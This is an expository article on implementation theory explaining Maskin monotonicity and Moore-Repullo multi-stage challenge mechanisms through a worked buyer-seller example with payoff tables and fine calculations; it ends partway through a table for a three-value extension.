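# Full implementation through multi-stage challenge mechanisms: how one outcome is made the only equilibrium

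## The problem of unwanted equilibria

Implementation theory is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know something the rule-writer does not. The rule-writer, or designer, wants a certain outcome, such as a fair price or the right level of spending on roads. Which outcome is right depends on facts that only the people concerned know, and they have their own reasons to distort them. So the designer sets up a game for them, attaches an outcome to every way of playing it, and predicts the result by finding the game's equilibria, the patterns of play from which nobody wants to depart. Leonid Hurwicz formalized the subject in papers of 1960 and 1972. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) called the wider field the "engineering" side of economic theory.

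A game can have several equilibria, so a designer may write rules under which one equilibrium gives the right outcome and still end up with a wrong outcome from another. Full implementation means that in every situation that could arise, every equilibrium gives the outcome the designer wanted.

An example from Oliver Hart and John Moore, presented in *Subgame Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012), shows why this is hard. A seller has one unit of a good, which costs her nothing to make. The good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. At a price *p*, the buyer gains the value minus *p* and the seller gains *p*. Both know the quality by the time they trade. They want a contract under which the good always changes hands at a price equal to its true value. The buyer then gains nothing from the sale, but the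 seller can compensate him with a payment when they sign. Because the price rises with quality, the seller has a reason to invest in quality beforehand, which addresses what economists call the hold-up problem.

In the standard vocabulary, the buyer and the seller are the agents. The state is the set of facts on which the right outcome depends, here whether the value is 10 or 14. The choice rule gives the desired outcome for each state, which is trade at 10 if the value is 10 and trade at 14 if it is 14. A mechanism is a set of game rules that specify what each agent may report or choose and which outcome and payments follow. Both agents know the state, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Economists call this complete information.

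A contract clause such as "the price is 14 if the quality is high" would not work, because no judge could enforce it. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, describe the state in such cases as observable but not verifiable, meaning that the parties see it but outsiders, in particular the courts, do not. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, note that the problem would vanish if a court could see the state too, since the contract could then attach the right outcome to each state. A court can see what the parties said and paid under the mechanism, so it can enforce the mechanism even though it cannot enforce the choice rule. The difficulty is that the same mechanism has to serve in both states, because no outsider can tell which state has come about.

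### Agreeing on a lie

The obvious mechanism, asking both parties what the good is worth, fails. Suppose that if they agree, they trade at the price they named, and if they disagree, the simplest rule applies and a coin toss decides between the two prices. The buyer would rather pay less whatever the quality, so he always says 10, and the seller always says 14. A coin toss then sets the price in both states, and the reports carry no information. In his lecture, Maskin discusses a similar mechanism, with two consumers and a choice of fuels, that fails for the same reason.

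A harsher response to disagreement at first seems to work better. Suppose that if the reports differ, the good stays where it is and each party pays 5 to a third party. The gains are then as follows, with the buyer's listed first.

| Reports | Value is 10 | Value is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 10 | 0, 10 | 4, 10 |
| Both say 14 | −4, 14 | 0, 14 |
| Reports differ | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing his own strategy while the others keep theirs. Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium in both states. When the value is 14 and the seller reports 14, the buyer gets 0 by agreeing and −5 by claiming 10, so he agrees.

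But every agreed lie is an equilibrium too. When the value is 14 and the seller says 10, the buyer gains 4 by also saying 10. If the buyer says 10, the seller gets 10 by agreeing and −5 by telling the truth. When the value is 10 and both say 14, the buyer loses 4 on the trade but prefers that to losing 5. Moore and Repullo describe this construction for any number of agents and any list of states. If everyone must name the state and any disagreement leads to a bad outcome, then telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is everyone naming the same false state.

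Adding a third agent is not enough to remove the unwanted equilibria either. Maskin and Sjöström (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, consider a planner who asks at least three agents for the state and ignores a lone dissenter. No agent can change the outcome alone, so any unanimous report, true or false, is an equilibrium.

Adjusting the penalty for disagreement removes one of the two lies. If disagreement meant no trade and no fines, a buyer facing a seller who says 14 for a good worth 10 would say 10 and get 0 instead of −4. The false "14" therefore survives only if disagreement costs the buyer at least 4. The false "10" is much harder to remove. It hurts the seller, so one might pay her to object by giving her 11 if she says 14 against the buyer's 10. But she would then also object when the good really is worth 10, because she cares only about money and 11 is more than 10 whatever the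 quality.

*Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) distinguishes partial implementation, which requires only that truth-telling be an equilibrium, from full implementation, which requires every equilibrium outcome to be desirable. Agree-or-be-punished achieves only partial implementation. Aghion and colleagues split full implementation into two requirements, that a good equilibrium exists and that no bad one does.

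Much of mechanism design requires only that some equilibrium produce the desired outcome, because of a result called the revelation principle. If an equilibrium of any mechanism delivers an outcome, a simpler mechanism, in which agents just report what they know, can deliver it too, with truth-telling as an equilibrium. Theorists can therefore limit their search to these simpler mechanisms. With complete information, the principle has, in Moore and Repullo's phrase, "almost no cutting power", because the threat of a bad outcome makes truth-telling an equilibrium for nearly any goal. The principle also doesn't rule out other equilibria in the simpler mechanism.

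Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, considers a designer who judges a mechanism by the whole set of payoffs she might get from its equilibria. She can safely restrict herself to honest-report mechanisms in every environment only if she scores each mechanism by its best equilibrium, so he calls the revelation principle a "principle of optimism". His proof builds a game in which two agents each want to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies. If they can only report their information, both honesty and lying are equilibria. If each agent also has an extra message that gives a higher payoff than any lie but a lower one than the truth, only the truthful equilibrium remains. Whitmeyer also shows that unrestricted use of money can remove the unwanted equilibria within an honest-report mechanism when the agents' private information is statistically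 independent. This does not help with a buyer and a seller who both know the same fact, because their information is not independent.

### Is the truth the natural thing to expect?

Even when truth is an equilibrium, the agents may all prefer a false one. Moore and Repullo give this in a footnote as their main reason for doubting that agents will settle on the truth simply because each expects the others to be honest. Their example is a manager who designs an incentive scheme to get hard work from a team that would rather shirk. If the scheme has an equilibrium in which everyone misreports and shirks, it is reasonable to think the team will find it.

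In the 10/14 case the two parties' interests are opposed, so there is no lie that both prefer, but this does little to make them report truthfully. As the table shows, the buyer prefers agreement on 10 and the seller prefers agreement on 14 in both states. Which one they reach may depend on who is more stubborn rather than on quality.

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, put 159 subjects into groups of two workers and one "staffer". Each worker was a beginner or an expert, knew only his own level, and sent a report that determined his task and salary. Honest reporting was an equilibrium, but so was everybody claiming to be an expert, which earned the workers more at the staffer's expense. Two beginners earned 2 each if both were honest and 4 each if both lied. When the reports had neutral labels ("Option A", "Option B"), the workers sent the pair of reports that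 suited them in 60.8% of cases. Both reported truthfully in 28.3% of cases, almost always when both were experts.

The experimenters then made lying explicit by having subjects type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", with the payoffs unchanged. The workers' favourite equilibrium became 39 percentage points less frequent, and the share of beginners who told the truth rose from about 20% to about 65%. This suggests that some people are reluctant to lie, and a designer can use that. But about a third of beginners still lied for small stakes, so this reluctance is a weak safeguard. The setting also differs from the buyer and seller's, because the workers did not know each other's type. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) points out that most work on full implementation leaves out this reluctance and assumes agents who maximise their own gain. Under that assumption, the mechanism itself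 has to eliminate the bad equilibria.

### Maskin's condition

Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, circulated in 1977 and published in 1999, shows when a designer can get rid of unwanted equilibria in mechanisms where everyone moves once and at the same time. The answer depends mainly on a property now called Maskin monotonicity. A choice rule has this property if, whenever it picks outcome *a* in one state, it also picks *a* in any other state where *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking. This means that every outcome an agent liked no better than *a* in the first state is still one he likes no better than *a* in the second.

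In symbols, write *f* for the choice rule and *u*ᵢ(*a*, θ) for agent *i*'s payoff from outcome *a* in state θ. The rule is monotonic if, whenever *a* = *f*(θ) and

*u*ᵢ(*a*, θ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*, θ) implies *u*ᵢ(*a*, θ′) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*, θ′), for every agent *i* and every outcome *b*,

it follows that *a* = *f*(θ′).

Maskin proved that any rule *f* that a one-round mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium must be monotonic. Suppose a mechanism fully implements *f*. In state θ it has an equilibrium with outcome *a* = *f*(θ). Each agent could bring about certain other outcomes by changing only his own move, and he likes none of them better than *a*. Now let the state change to θ′, where *a* has fallen in nobody's ranking. The same moves still lead to the same outcomes, and each agent still likes none of the outcomes within his reach better than *a*. The old strategies are therefore an equilibrium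 in θ′ too, with outcome *a*. Since the mechanism's only equilibrium outcome in θ′ is *f*(θ′), *f*(θ′) must equal *a*, as monotonicity requires.

A designer can eliminate an unwanted equilibrium only if someone has a reason to deviate from it in the new state that he did not have in the old one. Maskin's lecture illustrates this with an energy authority that must pick one fuel for Alice and Bob, who both know the state.

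| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

Alice picks Top or Bottom while Bob picks Left or Right. Top-Left gives oil, Top-Right coal, Bottom-Left nuclear power and Bottom-Right gas. In state 1 Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, and Alice then prefers Top, so they get oil. Oil is not an equilibrium in state 2, because Alice now prefers nuclear power to oil and can get it by switching to Bottom. Bob's best reply to Bottom is Right, which gives gas. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, which produces the intended outcome.

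Monotonicity alone is not quite enough, though Maskin calls the counterexamples "rather contrived". With three or more agents, it is enough when combined with a condition called no veto power, which requires the choice rule to accept any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank top. This condition holds automatically when the agents are dividing up money or goods, because each wants everything for themselves and so no two rank the same outcome top.

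Maskin and Sjöström prove the claim with a mechanism in which every agent names a state, an outcome and a whole number between 1 and *n*, the number of agents.

1. If all name the same state and the same outcome, and the choice rule picks that outcome in that state, they get it.
2. If exactly one agent departs from such a consensus, he gets the outcome he names instead, but only if he would like it no better than the consensus outcome were the consensus state true. Otherwise the consensus outcome stands.
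3. In every other case the numbers are added up, the remainder after division by *n* points to one agent, and that agent gets the outcome he named.

Suppose all agents report the same false state, and the resulting outcome is wrong for the true state. By monotonicity, some agent prefers another outcome to this one, but would not have preferred it in the reported state. He can get that outcome by dissenting, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium. If the agents disagree, at least all but one of them can pick a number that makes them the winner. This can be an equilibrium only if each of those agents already gets his favourite outcome, and by no veto power that outcome is acceptable in the true state.

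The second rule depends on identifying the one agent who disagrees with the others, which is harder with only two agents. Maskin observes that when Alice and Bob contradict each other, it may be impossible to tell which of them has deviated. Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, later found the exact condition for implementation with two agents, the leading case for contracts, and with three or more. Monotonicity is necessary for any number of agents, so it applies to the buyer and the seller too.

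### The price rule fails the test

Trade at 10 is the right outcome when the value is 10. Does it fall in anyone's ranking when the value is 14 instead?

The seller cares only about money, so her ranking is the same in both states. For the buyer, describe any outcome by the probability *q* that he gets the good and the sum *y* that he receives, which is negative when he pays. At value 10 his payoff is 10*q* + *y*, and trade at 10 gives him exactly 0. Take any outcome that he likes no better than that, so that 10*q* + *y* ≤ 0. At value 14 the same outcome gives him

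14*q* + *y* = (10*q* + *y*) + 4*q* ≤ 4*q* ≤ 4,

because *q* is at most 1. Trade at 10 now gives him 4. So no outcome has overtaken it, and a monotonic rule would have to keep the price at 10 when the good is worth 14. The price rule does not, and no one-round mechanism can fully implement it. A different starting price would not help, because the calculation is the same whatever the price. If the good is to change hands for certain in both states, then a one-round mechanism can secure only a single price for both.

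This also explains why one lie was easier to remove than the other. When the buyer's value falls from 14 to 10, trade at 14 falls in his ranking. He was indifferent between it and no trade, and now he would much rather not trade. A mild punishment was therefore enough to make him object to an inflated price. When his value rises from 10 to 14, trade at 10 becomes a better bargain for him and the seller likes it as much as before, so neither has a new reason to object to it.

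Sensible goals can fail monotonicity, especially when they specify who pays. Moore and Repullo give the example of a town deciding whether to build a bridge. Monotonicity seems harmless for the decision to build, since a town that should build the bridge should still build it if everybody comes to like it more. But suppose that every household would pay 1 for the bridge in one state, that the first household would pay 100 in another, and that the bridge costs less than the number of households. Building is right in both states, but a rule that charges the first household more in the second state is not monotonic, because building with the original charges has not become less attractive to anyone. Any goal that ties what people pay to how much they value something can have this problem. Voting rules can also fail monotonicity. Maskin and Sjöström report that if voters may hold any strict ranking,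 and each of at least three candidates is the right choice in some state, then the only monotonic rules that always name a single winner are dictatorial.

### Empty threats

The impossibility holds for Nash equilibrium, a lenient test that allows equilibria no sensible person would play. Theorists can keep the goal by ruling those equilibria out. Some exclude strategies that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse, while Moore and Repullo rule out the unwanted equilibria by letting the agents take turns.

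Suppose the buyer values the good at 14, and the contract lets the seller name a single price, which the buyer must accept or refuse. The buyer plans to refuse anything above 10. A seller who believes this asks for 10, and he accepts. This is a Nash equilibrium, since she cannot gain by asking for more, which he would refuse, and he has no better plan given that she asks for 10. But it survives only because she never asks for more. If she asked for 13, he would lose a gain of 1 by refusing, so his threat to refuse is not credible.

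A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires each agent's strategy to be a best reply from every point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. If the value is 14, the buyer must then accept any price below 14, so the seller asks for 14. If the value is 10, she asks for 10. Two moves in sequence can thus implement a rule that no single round of simultaneous moves can. Monotonicity no longer binds because the false equilibrium, though still a Nash equilibrium, is not subgame-perfect.

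This simple mechanism works here because the rule leaves the buyer with nothing, which is also what a seller with the final say on price would choose. If the parties had wanted a price of half the value, 5 or 7, she would still have asked for 10 or 14. Moore and Repullo's method does not need the desired outcome to match what one party would choose anyway. One agent reports the state, and the other may challenge the report. If challenged, the first agent must choose between two options, and he would prefer one if his report were true and the other if it were false. He might threaten to choose as though his lie were the truth, but the challenger knows that he would lose by carrying out the threat.

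## A challenge and a test, worked with numbers

The sale of the 10/14 good is simple enough to show every payment in a challenge mechanism. The version below is from Aghion and colleagues, who take it from Hart and Moore. Only the buyer reports the quality. The seller can dispute a report of "low", and a third party with no stake in the sale collects any fines.

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he says "high", he buys the good for 14 and the game ends.
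2. If he says "low", the seller can let the report stand, in which case he buys the good for 10 and the game ends. Or she can challenge it.
3. If she challenges, the buyer at once pays a fine of 9 to the third party. He then receives a counter-offer, which is the chance to buy the good for 6.
4. If he accepts the counter-offer, the seller gets his 6, and the third party passes the fine of 9 on to her.
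5. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides which of the two gets the good.

A court can enforce all of this. The game can end in four ways, and for each the table gives the buyer's gain, then the seller's.

| How the game ends | Value is 14 | Value is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| "Low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer accepts | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
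| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

A buyer who accepts the counter-offer pays 9 + 6 = 15 in all, while one who refuses has paid 9 for a 50% chance of getting the good. If he judges a gamble by its average result, that chance is worth 7 to him if he values the good at 14, and 5 if he values it at 10.

The seller's figures in the last row are open to question. She cares only about money in this example, yet Aghion and colleagues credit her with half of the good's value after the coin toss, as if she could use the good herself or sell it at full value. If the good is useless to her, she ends up with −9 in both states. The game has the same solution either way.

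### Solving it backwards

We find the subgame-perfect equilibrium by working out what the person making the last decision would do, then moving back one step at a time.

Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer has said "low". If the seller challenges, he pays the fine and cannot get it back, so it does not affect his next choice. Buying at 6 gives him 14 − 6 = 8 and the coin toss gives him 7, so he buys and ends up with −1 after the fine instead of −2. The seller anticipates this and challenges, because she expects 15 from a challenge and only 10 from letting the report stand. The buyer anticipates the challenge, so he says "high" and gets 0 instead of −1.

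Now suppose the good is worth 10 and the buyer has truthfully said "low". After a challenge, buying at 6 would give him 4 and the coin toss gives him 5, so he refuses to buy and ends with −4 instead of −5. A challenge would therefore leave the seller with −4, or −9 if the good is useless to her. She gets 10 if she lets the report stand, so she does not challenge. The buyer gets 0 by saying "low" and would get −4 by saying "high", so he says "low".

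Nobody is indifferent at any of these decisions, so each state has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. The good sells for 14 when it is worth 14 and for 10 when it is worth 10, which no one-round mechanism can guarantee. In equilibrium, the seller never challenges and nobody pays a fine.

### Where the 6 and the 9 come from

The numbers must satisfy three conditions, which *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) names after the three decisions. The counter-offer condition requires that the buyer want to accept the counter-offer after a lie and refuse it after the truth. The appropriate-challenge condition requires that the seller want to challenge lies and only lies. The truth-telling condition requires that the buyer do better by telling the truth at the start.

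Take the counter-offer first. Write θ for the good's value and *c* for the counter-offer price. The buyer accepts if

θ − *c* > θ/2, that is, if θ > 2*c*.

At a price of 6, the buyer accepts only if the good is worth more than 12, halfway between the two possible values. Any price between 5 and 7 would separate those values. At a price of 4, an honest buyer with a good worth 10 would also accept, since he would get 6 by accepting and 5 by refusing. The seller would then collect 4 + 9 = 13 by challenging him, so she would challenge every report of "low". At a price of 8, a buyer who lied about a good worth 14 would refuse, since he would get 6 by accepting and 7 by refusing, and the seller would never challenge.

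The fine does not appear in this inequality, because the buyer pays it whichever way he chooses. An honest buyer who faces a false challenge therefore loses his 9 even if he refuses the counter-offer, as he should. Refunding him would seem fairer but would encourage lying, because a liar with a good worth 14 could also refuse, recover his 9 and keep a free half-chance of the good, worth 7 to him, which is better than the 0 he gets for honesty. Any refund available to an honest buyer is also available to a liar who behaves like one. The rules can be this harsh because, in equilibrium, the seller never challenges an honest buyer.

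A liar who accepts the counter-offer pays 6 plus the fine, *F*, while telling the truth would have cost him 14. Lying therefore costs him more only if 6 + *F* > 14, so the fine must be greater than 8. With a fine of 9 he pays 15, which is 1 more than if he had told the truth.

The seller must also gain by exposing a lie. If the third party kept the buyer's fine, a successful challenge would bring her only the 6, so she would rather let the lie pass and take 10. She needs more than 4 of the fine, and under these rules she gets all of it. After a refusal, however, the buyer's fine must go to the third party, so that the buyer loses money the seller does not gain. If the seller received it and paid no fine of her own, a false challenge would bring her 9 plus a half-chance of a good worth 10. Counting that half-chance as 5, she would get 14, so she would challenge an honest buyer too.

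The second fine, which the seller pays, is not needed to deter a false challenge that she expects the buyer to refuse. When the good is worth 10, such a challenge would leave her with 5 at most even without the fine, and she gets 10 by keeping quiet. The fine protects against a seller who hopes that an honest buyer will accept by mistake. Without it, a false challenge is profitable if she thinks the chance of such a mistake is above 1/2. With it, the chance has to exceed 14/19, or about 74%. But the fine also makes a justified challenge riskier for her, because she has to be at least 12/17 (about 71%) sure that a lying buyer will accept, compared with 3/8 without the fine.

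### A thin margin at the last step

The weakest point of the game is the buyer's choice after a challenge. In either state, he loses only 1 by choosing wrongly. A buyer who is caught lying and is angry enough to refuse gives up 1 and reduces the seller's payoff by 17, from 15 to −2. Subgame perfection assumes that he would never do this, however small his loss.

A larger fine does not help here, since the buyer pays it in either case. Changing the counter-offer price does not help either. The liar's loss from refusing is 7 − *c*, and the honest buyer's loss from accepting is *c* − 5. These always add up to 2, so a price that makes one mistake more costly makes the other less so. The total is half the difference between the two possible values. If the good could be worth either 13 or 14, the total would be only 0.5, and an even split would make each mistake cost the buyer 0.25.

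The coin toss is partly responsible. If a refusal left the good unsold, the buyer would accept whenever its value exceeded the counter-offer price. The price could then be 12, each mistake would cost him 2, and any fine above 2 would make lying unprofitable.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues test a variant without the coin toss in the laboratory. The good is worth 70 or 20, the parties want to trade at half its value, and the third party destroys the good if the buyer refuses the counter-offer. The fine is 25, and so is the counter-offer price after a report of "low". A buyer caught lying gets 70 − 25 − 25 = 20 by accepting and −25 by refusing. The seller gets 50 if he accepts and −25 if he refuses. Refusing therefore takes 75 from her and costs him 45, or 60 cents for every dollar she loses. In the 10/14 game the same revenge costs him about 6 cents on the dollar. The experimenters chose their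 numbers to make revenge expensive, so that they could study other ways the mechanism might fail.

### The same game played in one round

The order of moves matters even though both parties know the quality from the start. To see why, suppose each party writes a complete plan in advance and gives it to a referee, who plays the game for them. The buyer specifies what he will announce and whether he will accept a counter-offer, and the seller specifies whether she will challenge a report of "low". With the same payments as before, the gains when the good is worth 14 are as follows.

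| Buyer's plan | Seller plans to challenge "low" | Seller plans to let "low" stand |
|---|---|---|
| Say "high" | 0, 14 | 0, 14 |
| Say "low", accept if challenged | −1, 15 | 4, 10 |
| Say "low", refuse if challenged | −2, −2 | 4, 10 |

The top left cell is the equilibrium the designer wants. The buyer says "high" because the seller would challenge a lie, and the seller gains nothing by changing her plan because the referee never uses it.

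But the bottom right cell is also a Nash equilibrium. The buyer says "low" and plans to refuse any counter-offer, and the seller plans not to challenge, so the good worth 14 sells for 10. If she challenged, her payoff would fall from 10 to −2, and he already gets 4, the most he can get. The seller is better off not challenging whenever she thinks the chance that he will refuse is more than 5/17, or about 29%.

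This same pair of plans gives the right outcome when the good is worth 10, where the buyer says "low" and is ready to refuse the counter-offer, and the seller lets his report stand. Aghion and colleagues point out that, by Maskin's argument, it remains an equilibrium in the other state because trade at 10 doesn't fall in anyone's ranking when the value rises. Changing the fine or the counter-offer price cannot remove this equilibrium as long as the mechanism still gives the right outcome when the value is 10.

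Subgame perfection rules out the buyer's threat to refuse the counter-offer. In the one-round game the threat costs him nothing, because the seller does not challenge and the referee never has to carry it out. When the parties move in turn, his strategy must also be a best reply after she has challenged, he has paid 9 and he faces the counter-offer. Refusing then gives him −2 and accepting gives him −1, so he accepts. The seller therefore challenges the lie, since doing so brings her 15. The lie now costs the buyer 1, so he stops telling it.

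Deleting bad plans from the one-round game gives the same result. Planning to refuse is never better for this buyer than planning to accept, and it is worse if the seller challenges, so it can be deleted. Planning to let "low" stand is then never better for the seller than planning to challenge. Once that plan is deleted too, the buyer's best plan is to say "high". Moore and Repullo describe subgame perfection as closely related to this reasoning, called dominance solvability, which theorists of voting had used since the 1960s.

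The opening example in Moore and Repullo has the same structure but no fines. Two agents exchange goods, and the right allocation depends on their preferences. If agent 2 challenges agent 1's report, agent 1 must choose between two other allocations. In a one-round game, agent 1 could lie and threaten to choose as an honest agent would, which Moore and Repullo call an "incredible threat".

### The seller's empty threat

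A less obvious false equilibrium exists when the good is worth 10. Suppose the seller plans to challenge any report of "low", true or not. A buyer who honestly reports "low" would then refuse the counter-offer and end up with −4. Saying "high" also leaves him with −4, since he pays 14 for a good worth 10. With a fine of exactly 9, saying "high" is therefore one of his best replies, and the seller is happy to collect 14. With a larger fine, the buyer would strictly prefer to overpay.

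Here the seller makes the empty threat. If the buyer did say "low" and she challenged him, he would refuse, and she would end up with −4 instead of 10. Subgame perfection removes this equilibrium at the challenge step, one move earlier than it removes the false "low".

A designer can also remove it without relying on subgame perfection, by setting the fine between 8 and 9. With a fine of 8.5, for example, an honest buyer who refuses after a false challenge loses 3.5, which is less than the 4 he loses by overpaying. He would then report "low" whatever he expected the seller to do, and a buyer who lies about a good worth 14 would still end up with −0.5. As in the agree-or-be-punished mechanism, the inflated price is the easier of the two lies to remove.

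In the 10/14 game, a larger fine makes lying less attractive, but it also makes honesty more frightening to a buyer who is not sure that the seller will behave sensibly. A designer might overlook this second effect and choose a large fine to be sure of deterring lies, since fines are usually easier to raise than to calibrate. In laboratory experiments, fear of false challenges has a large effect on how people play these games.

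### The accused decides who pays

A bonus for objecting did not work in the one-round mechanism, because a seller who cares only about money would claim it whatever the quality. Her preferences are the same here. In both states, she prefers an accepted counter-offer to an unchallenged sale at 10, and that sale to a refused counter-offer. But the buyer responds differently in the two states, so she gains from a challenge only when he will confirm it by accepting the counter-offer. Nobody has to believe her, because her challenge forces the buyer to choose, and his choice determines whether she collects his fine or pays one herself.

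The buyer chooses between getting the good for certain, having paid 15, and getting it with probability one half, having paid 9. Moore and Repullo call such outcomes a test pair, because his ranking of them depends on whether his report was true. When the good's value to him rises from 10 to 14, the first outcome becomes worth 4 more to him and the second only 2 more, which reverses his ranking.

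Trade at 10 does not fall in the buyer's ranking, so the stage mechanism relies on this reversal between two other outcomes. Both are worse for him than an honest sale, and neither occurs in equilibrium. The threat of using them is enough to prevent a buyer whose good is worth 14 from buying it at 10.

For the threat to work, the seller has to know which of the two he would choose, and he has to know that she knows. Complete information guarantees both. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, mechanisms of this type can implement almost any rule when the agents have complete information, but this result no longer holds if there are small errors in what they know. If signals are slightly unreliable, a seller who hears "low" may conclude that her own signal was wrong.

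In the 10/14 game, only the buyer faces a test, because the seller's preferences are the same in both states. Many contracts and public projects depend on facts about several people, such as a supplier's costs and a customer's valuation. A mechanism for these cases has to put each person in the buyer's position in turn and let someone else who knows the truth challenge them.

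## Eliciting any preferences when money is available

Moore and Repullo solve this problem for two agents who face a joint decision and can make payments. They assume transferable utility, meaning each agent's payoff is the value he places on the decision plus any money he receives or minus any money he pays.

Call the decision *d*. It could be the width of a road, or whether a good changes hands. Agent 1 has a type, θ₁, which determines how much each possible decision is worth to him, and agent 2 has a type, θ₂. Agent 1 pays *t*₁ and agent 2 receives *t*₂, so their payoffs are

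*u*₁(*d*, θ₁) − *t*₁ for agent 1 and *u*₂(*d*, θ₂) + *t*₂ for agent 2.

The state is the pair of types, and both agents know it. For every state, the choice rule specifies a decision *D*(θ₁, θ₂) and two payments, *T*₁(θ₁, θ₂) and *T*₂(θ₁, θ₂), either of which can be negative. The rule can take almost any form. For example, it can charge people according to how much they value the decision, which no one-round mechanism could do for the bridge.

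### One phase for each agent

The mechanism has two phases. The first one elicits agent 1's type.

1. Agent 1 announces a type, θ₁.
2. Agent 2 either agrees, in which case phase 1 ends, or challenges by naming a different type, φ₁.
3. If agent 2 challenges, agent 1 chooses between {*x*; *t*(*x*) + Δ} and {*y*; *t*(*y*) + Δ}. The first entry in each pair is a decision and the second is what he pays. The game then ends.

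Agent 1 pays a fine of Δ whichever option he chooses. If he chooses *y*, he confirms the challenge, and agent 2 receives his whole payment, *t*(*y*) + Δ. If he chooses *x*, the challenge fails, agent 2 receives only *t*(*x*) − Δ, and the remaining 2Δ of agent 1's payment goes to a third party.

If agent 2 agrees in phase 1, the agents swap roles for phase 2, where agent 2 announces a type and agent 1 may challenge. If nobody challenges in either phase, the agents get the decision and payments that the choice rule specifies for the two announced types.

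The options *x* and *y*, with their payments, form a test pair. They depend on both the announced type and the type agent 2 named, and they satisfy two inequalities:

*u*₁(*x*, θ₁) − *t*(*x*) > *u*₁(*y*, θ₁) − *t*(*y*),

*u*₁(*x*, φ₁) − *t*(*x*) < *u*₁(*y*, φ₁) − *t*(*y*).

An agent of the announced type prefers *x*, and an agent of the type named in the challenge prefers *y*. As before, the fine cancels out. In the 10/14 game, *x* corresponds to refusing the counter-offer and *y* to accepting it, as Aghion and colleagues point out.

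### Finding a test pair

The two inequalities can be combined into one line:

*u*₁(*x*, θ₁) − *u*₁(*y*, θ₁) > *t*(*x*) − *t*(*y*) > *u*₁(*x*, φ₁) − *u*₁(*y*, φ₁).

The designer therefore needs two decisions whose difference in value is not the same for the two types. She can then set the difference in payments anywhere between the two types' differences in value. For the good worth 10 or 14, let *x* be no trade and *y* be trade. At any counter-offer price between 10 and 14, only the type that values the good at 14 would choose to trade.

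Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, build their test pairs from cash. Suppose agent 1 claims that a decision is worth 10 to him and agent 2 believes it is worth more. Agent 1 must then choose between the decision and no trade plus a sum slightly above 10. If his claim was true, he takes the cash, and if the decision is worth more to him than the cash, he takes the decision. If agent 2 instead believes the claim is too high, the sum is set slightly below the claimed value, and agent 1 would accept it only if he had exaggerated. Choosing between a good and 12 in cash is the same as choosing whether to buy the good for 12, so a counter-offer is such a test.

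### How large the fine has to be

Suppose first that agent 1's true type is φ₁ and he announces θ₁. If agent 2 challenges by naming φ₁, he chooses *y*. Lying is unprofitable if this leaves him worse off than the truth would have:

Δ > [*u*₁(*y*, φ₁) − *t*(*y*)] − [*u*₁(*D*(φ₁, θ₂), φ₁) − *T*₁(φ₁, θ₂)].

Agent 2 must also gain by exposing the lie. If she lets it stand, she gets what the choice rule gives her when agent 1 is of type θ₁. A justified challenge is profitable if

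Δ > [*u*₂(*D*(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂) + *T*₂(θ₁, θ₂)] − [*u*₂(*y*, θ₂) + *t*(*y*)].

Finally, suppose θ₁ was the truth. Agent 1 will answer any challenge by choosing *x*, so a false challenge costs agent 2 money if

Δ > [*u*₂(*x*, θ₂) + *t*(*x*)] − [*u*₂(*D*(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂) + *T*₂(θ₁, θ₂)].

All three conditions set a minimum for Δ, and none sets a maximum, so a fine larger than the largest of these minimums, over all states and all possible challenges, satisfies every condition. The mechanism therefore works for almost any choice rule, because the rule affects only how large the fine must be.

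The rest of the argument uses backward induction. In phase 2 the same conditions apply with the roles reversed. They hold whatever type the agents agreed on in phase 1, so agent 2 tells the truth in phase 2 even if agent 1's lie went unchallenged. In phase 1, agent 2 therefore knows exactly how much she would lose by leaving a lie unchallenged, and she challenges it. Agent 1 anticipates this and tells the truth.

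With more than two types, agent 2 may have several accusations to choose from. If agent 1 has told the truth, all of them fail, because in every test pair the announced type prefers *x*. If he has lied, naming his true type always works, and some wrong accusations may work too.

### A good worth 10, 14 or 20

Suppose the good could be worth 10, 14 or 20 to the buyer, costs the seller nothing to make and is useless to her. The parties again want a price equal to its value to the buyer. The buyer announces a value, and the seller may accept it or name a higher one. If she names a higher one, the counter-offer price is midway between the two. If the buyer refuses the counter-offer, there is no trade and each party pays the fine to a third party. The seller doesn't need to be able to name a lower value, because the buyer has no reason to overstate a value he would have to pay.

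The table below lists the gains when the fine is 6, with the buyer's first, assuming that the buyer makes the better choice for himself after a challenge.

| Buyer's report and seller's response | Value is 10 | Value is 14 | Value is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10", no challenge | 0, 10 | 4, 10 | 10, 10 |
| "10", seller names 14, price 12 | −6, −6 | −4, 18 | 2, 18 |
| "10", seller names 20, price 15 | −6, −6 | −6, −6 | −1, 21 |
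| "14", no challenge | −4, 14 | 0, 14 | 6, 14 |
| "14", seller names 20, price 17 | −6, −6 | −6, −6 | −3, 23 |
| "20" | −10, 20 | −6, 20 | 0, 20 |

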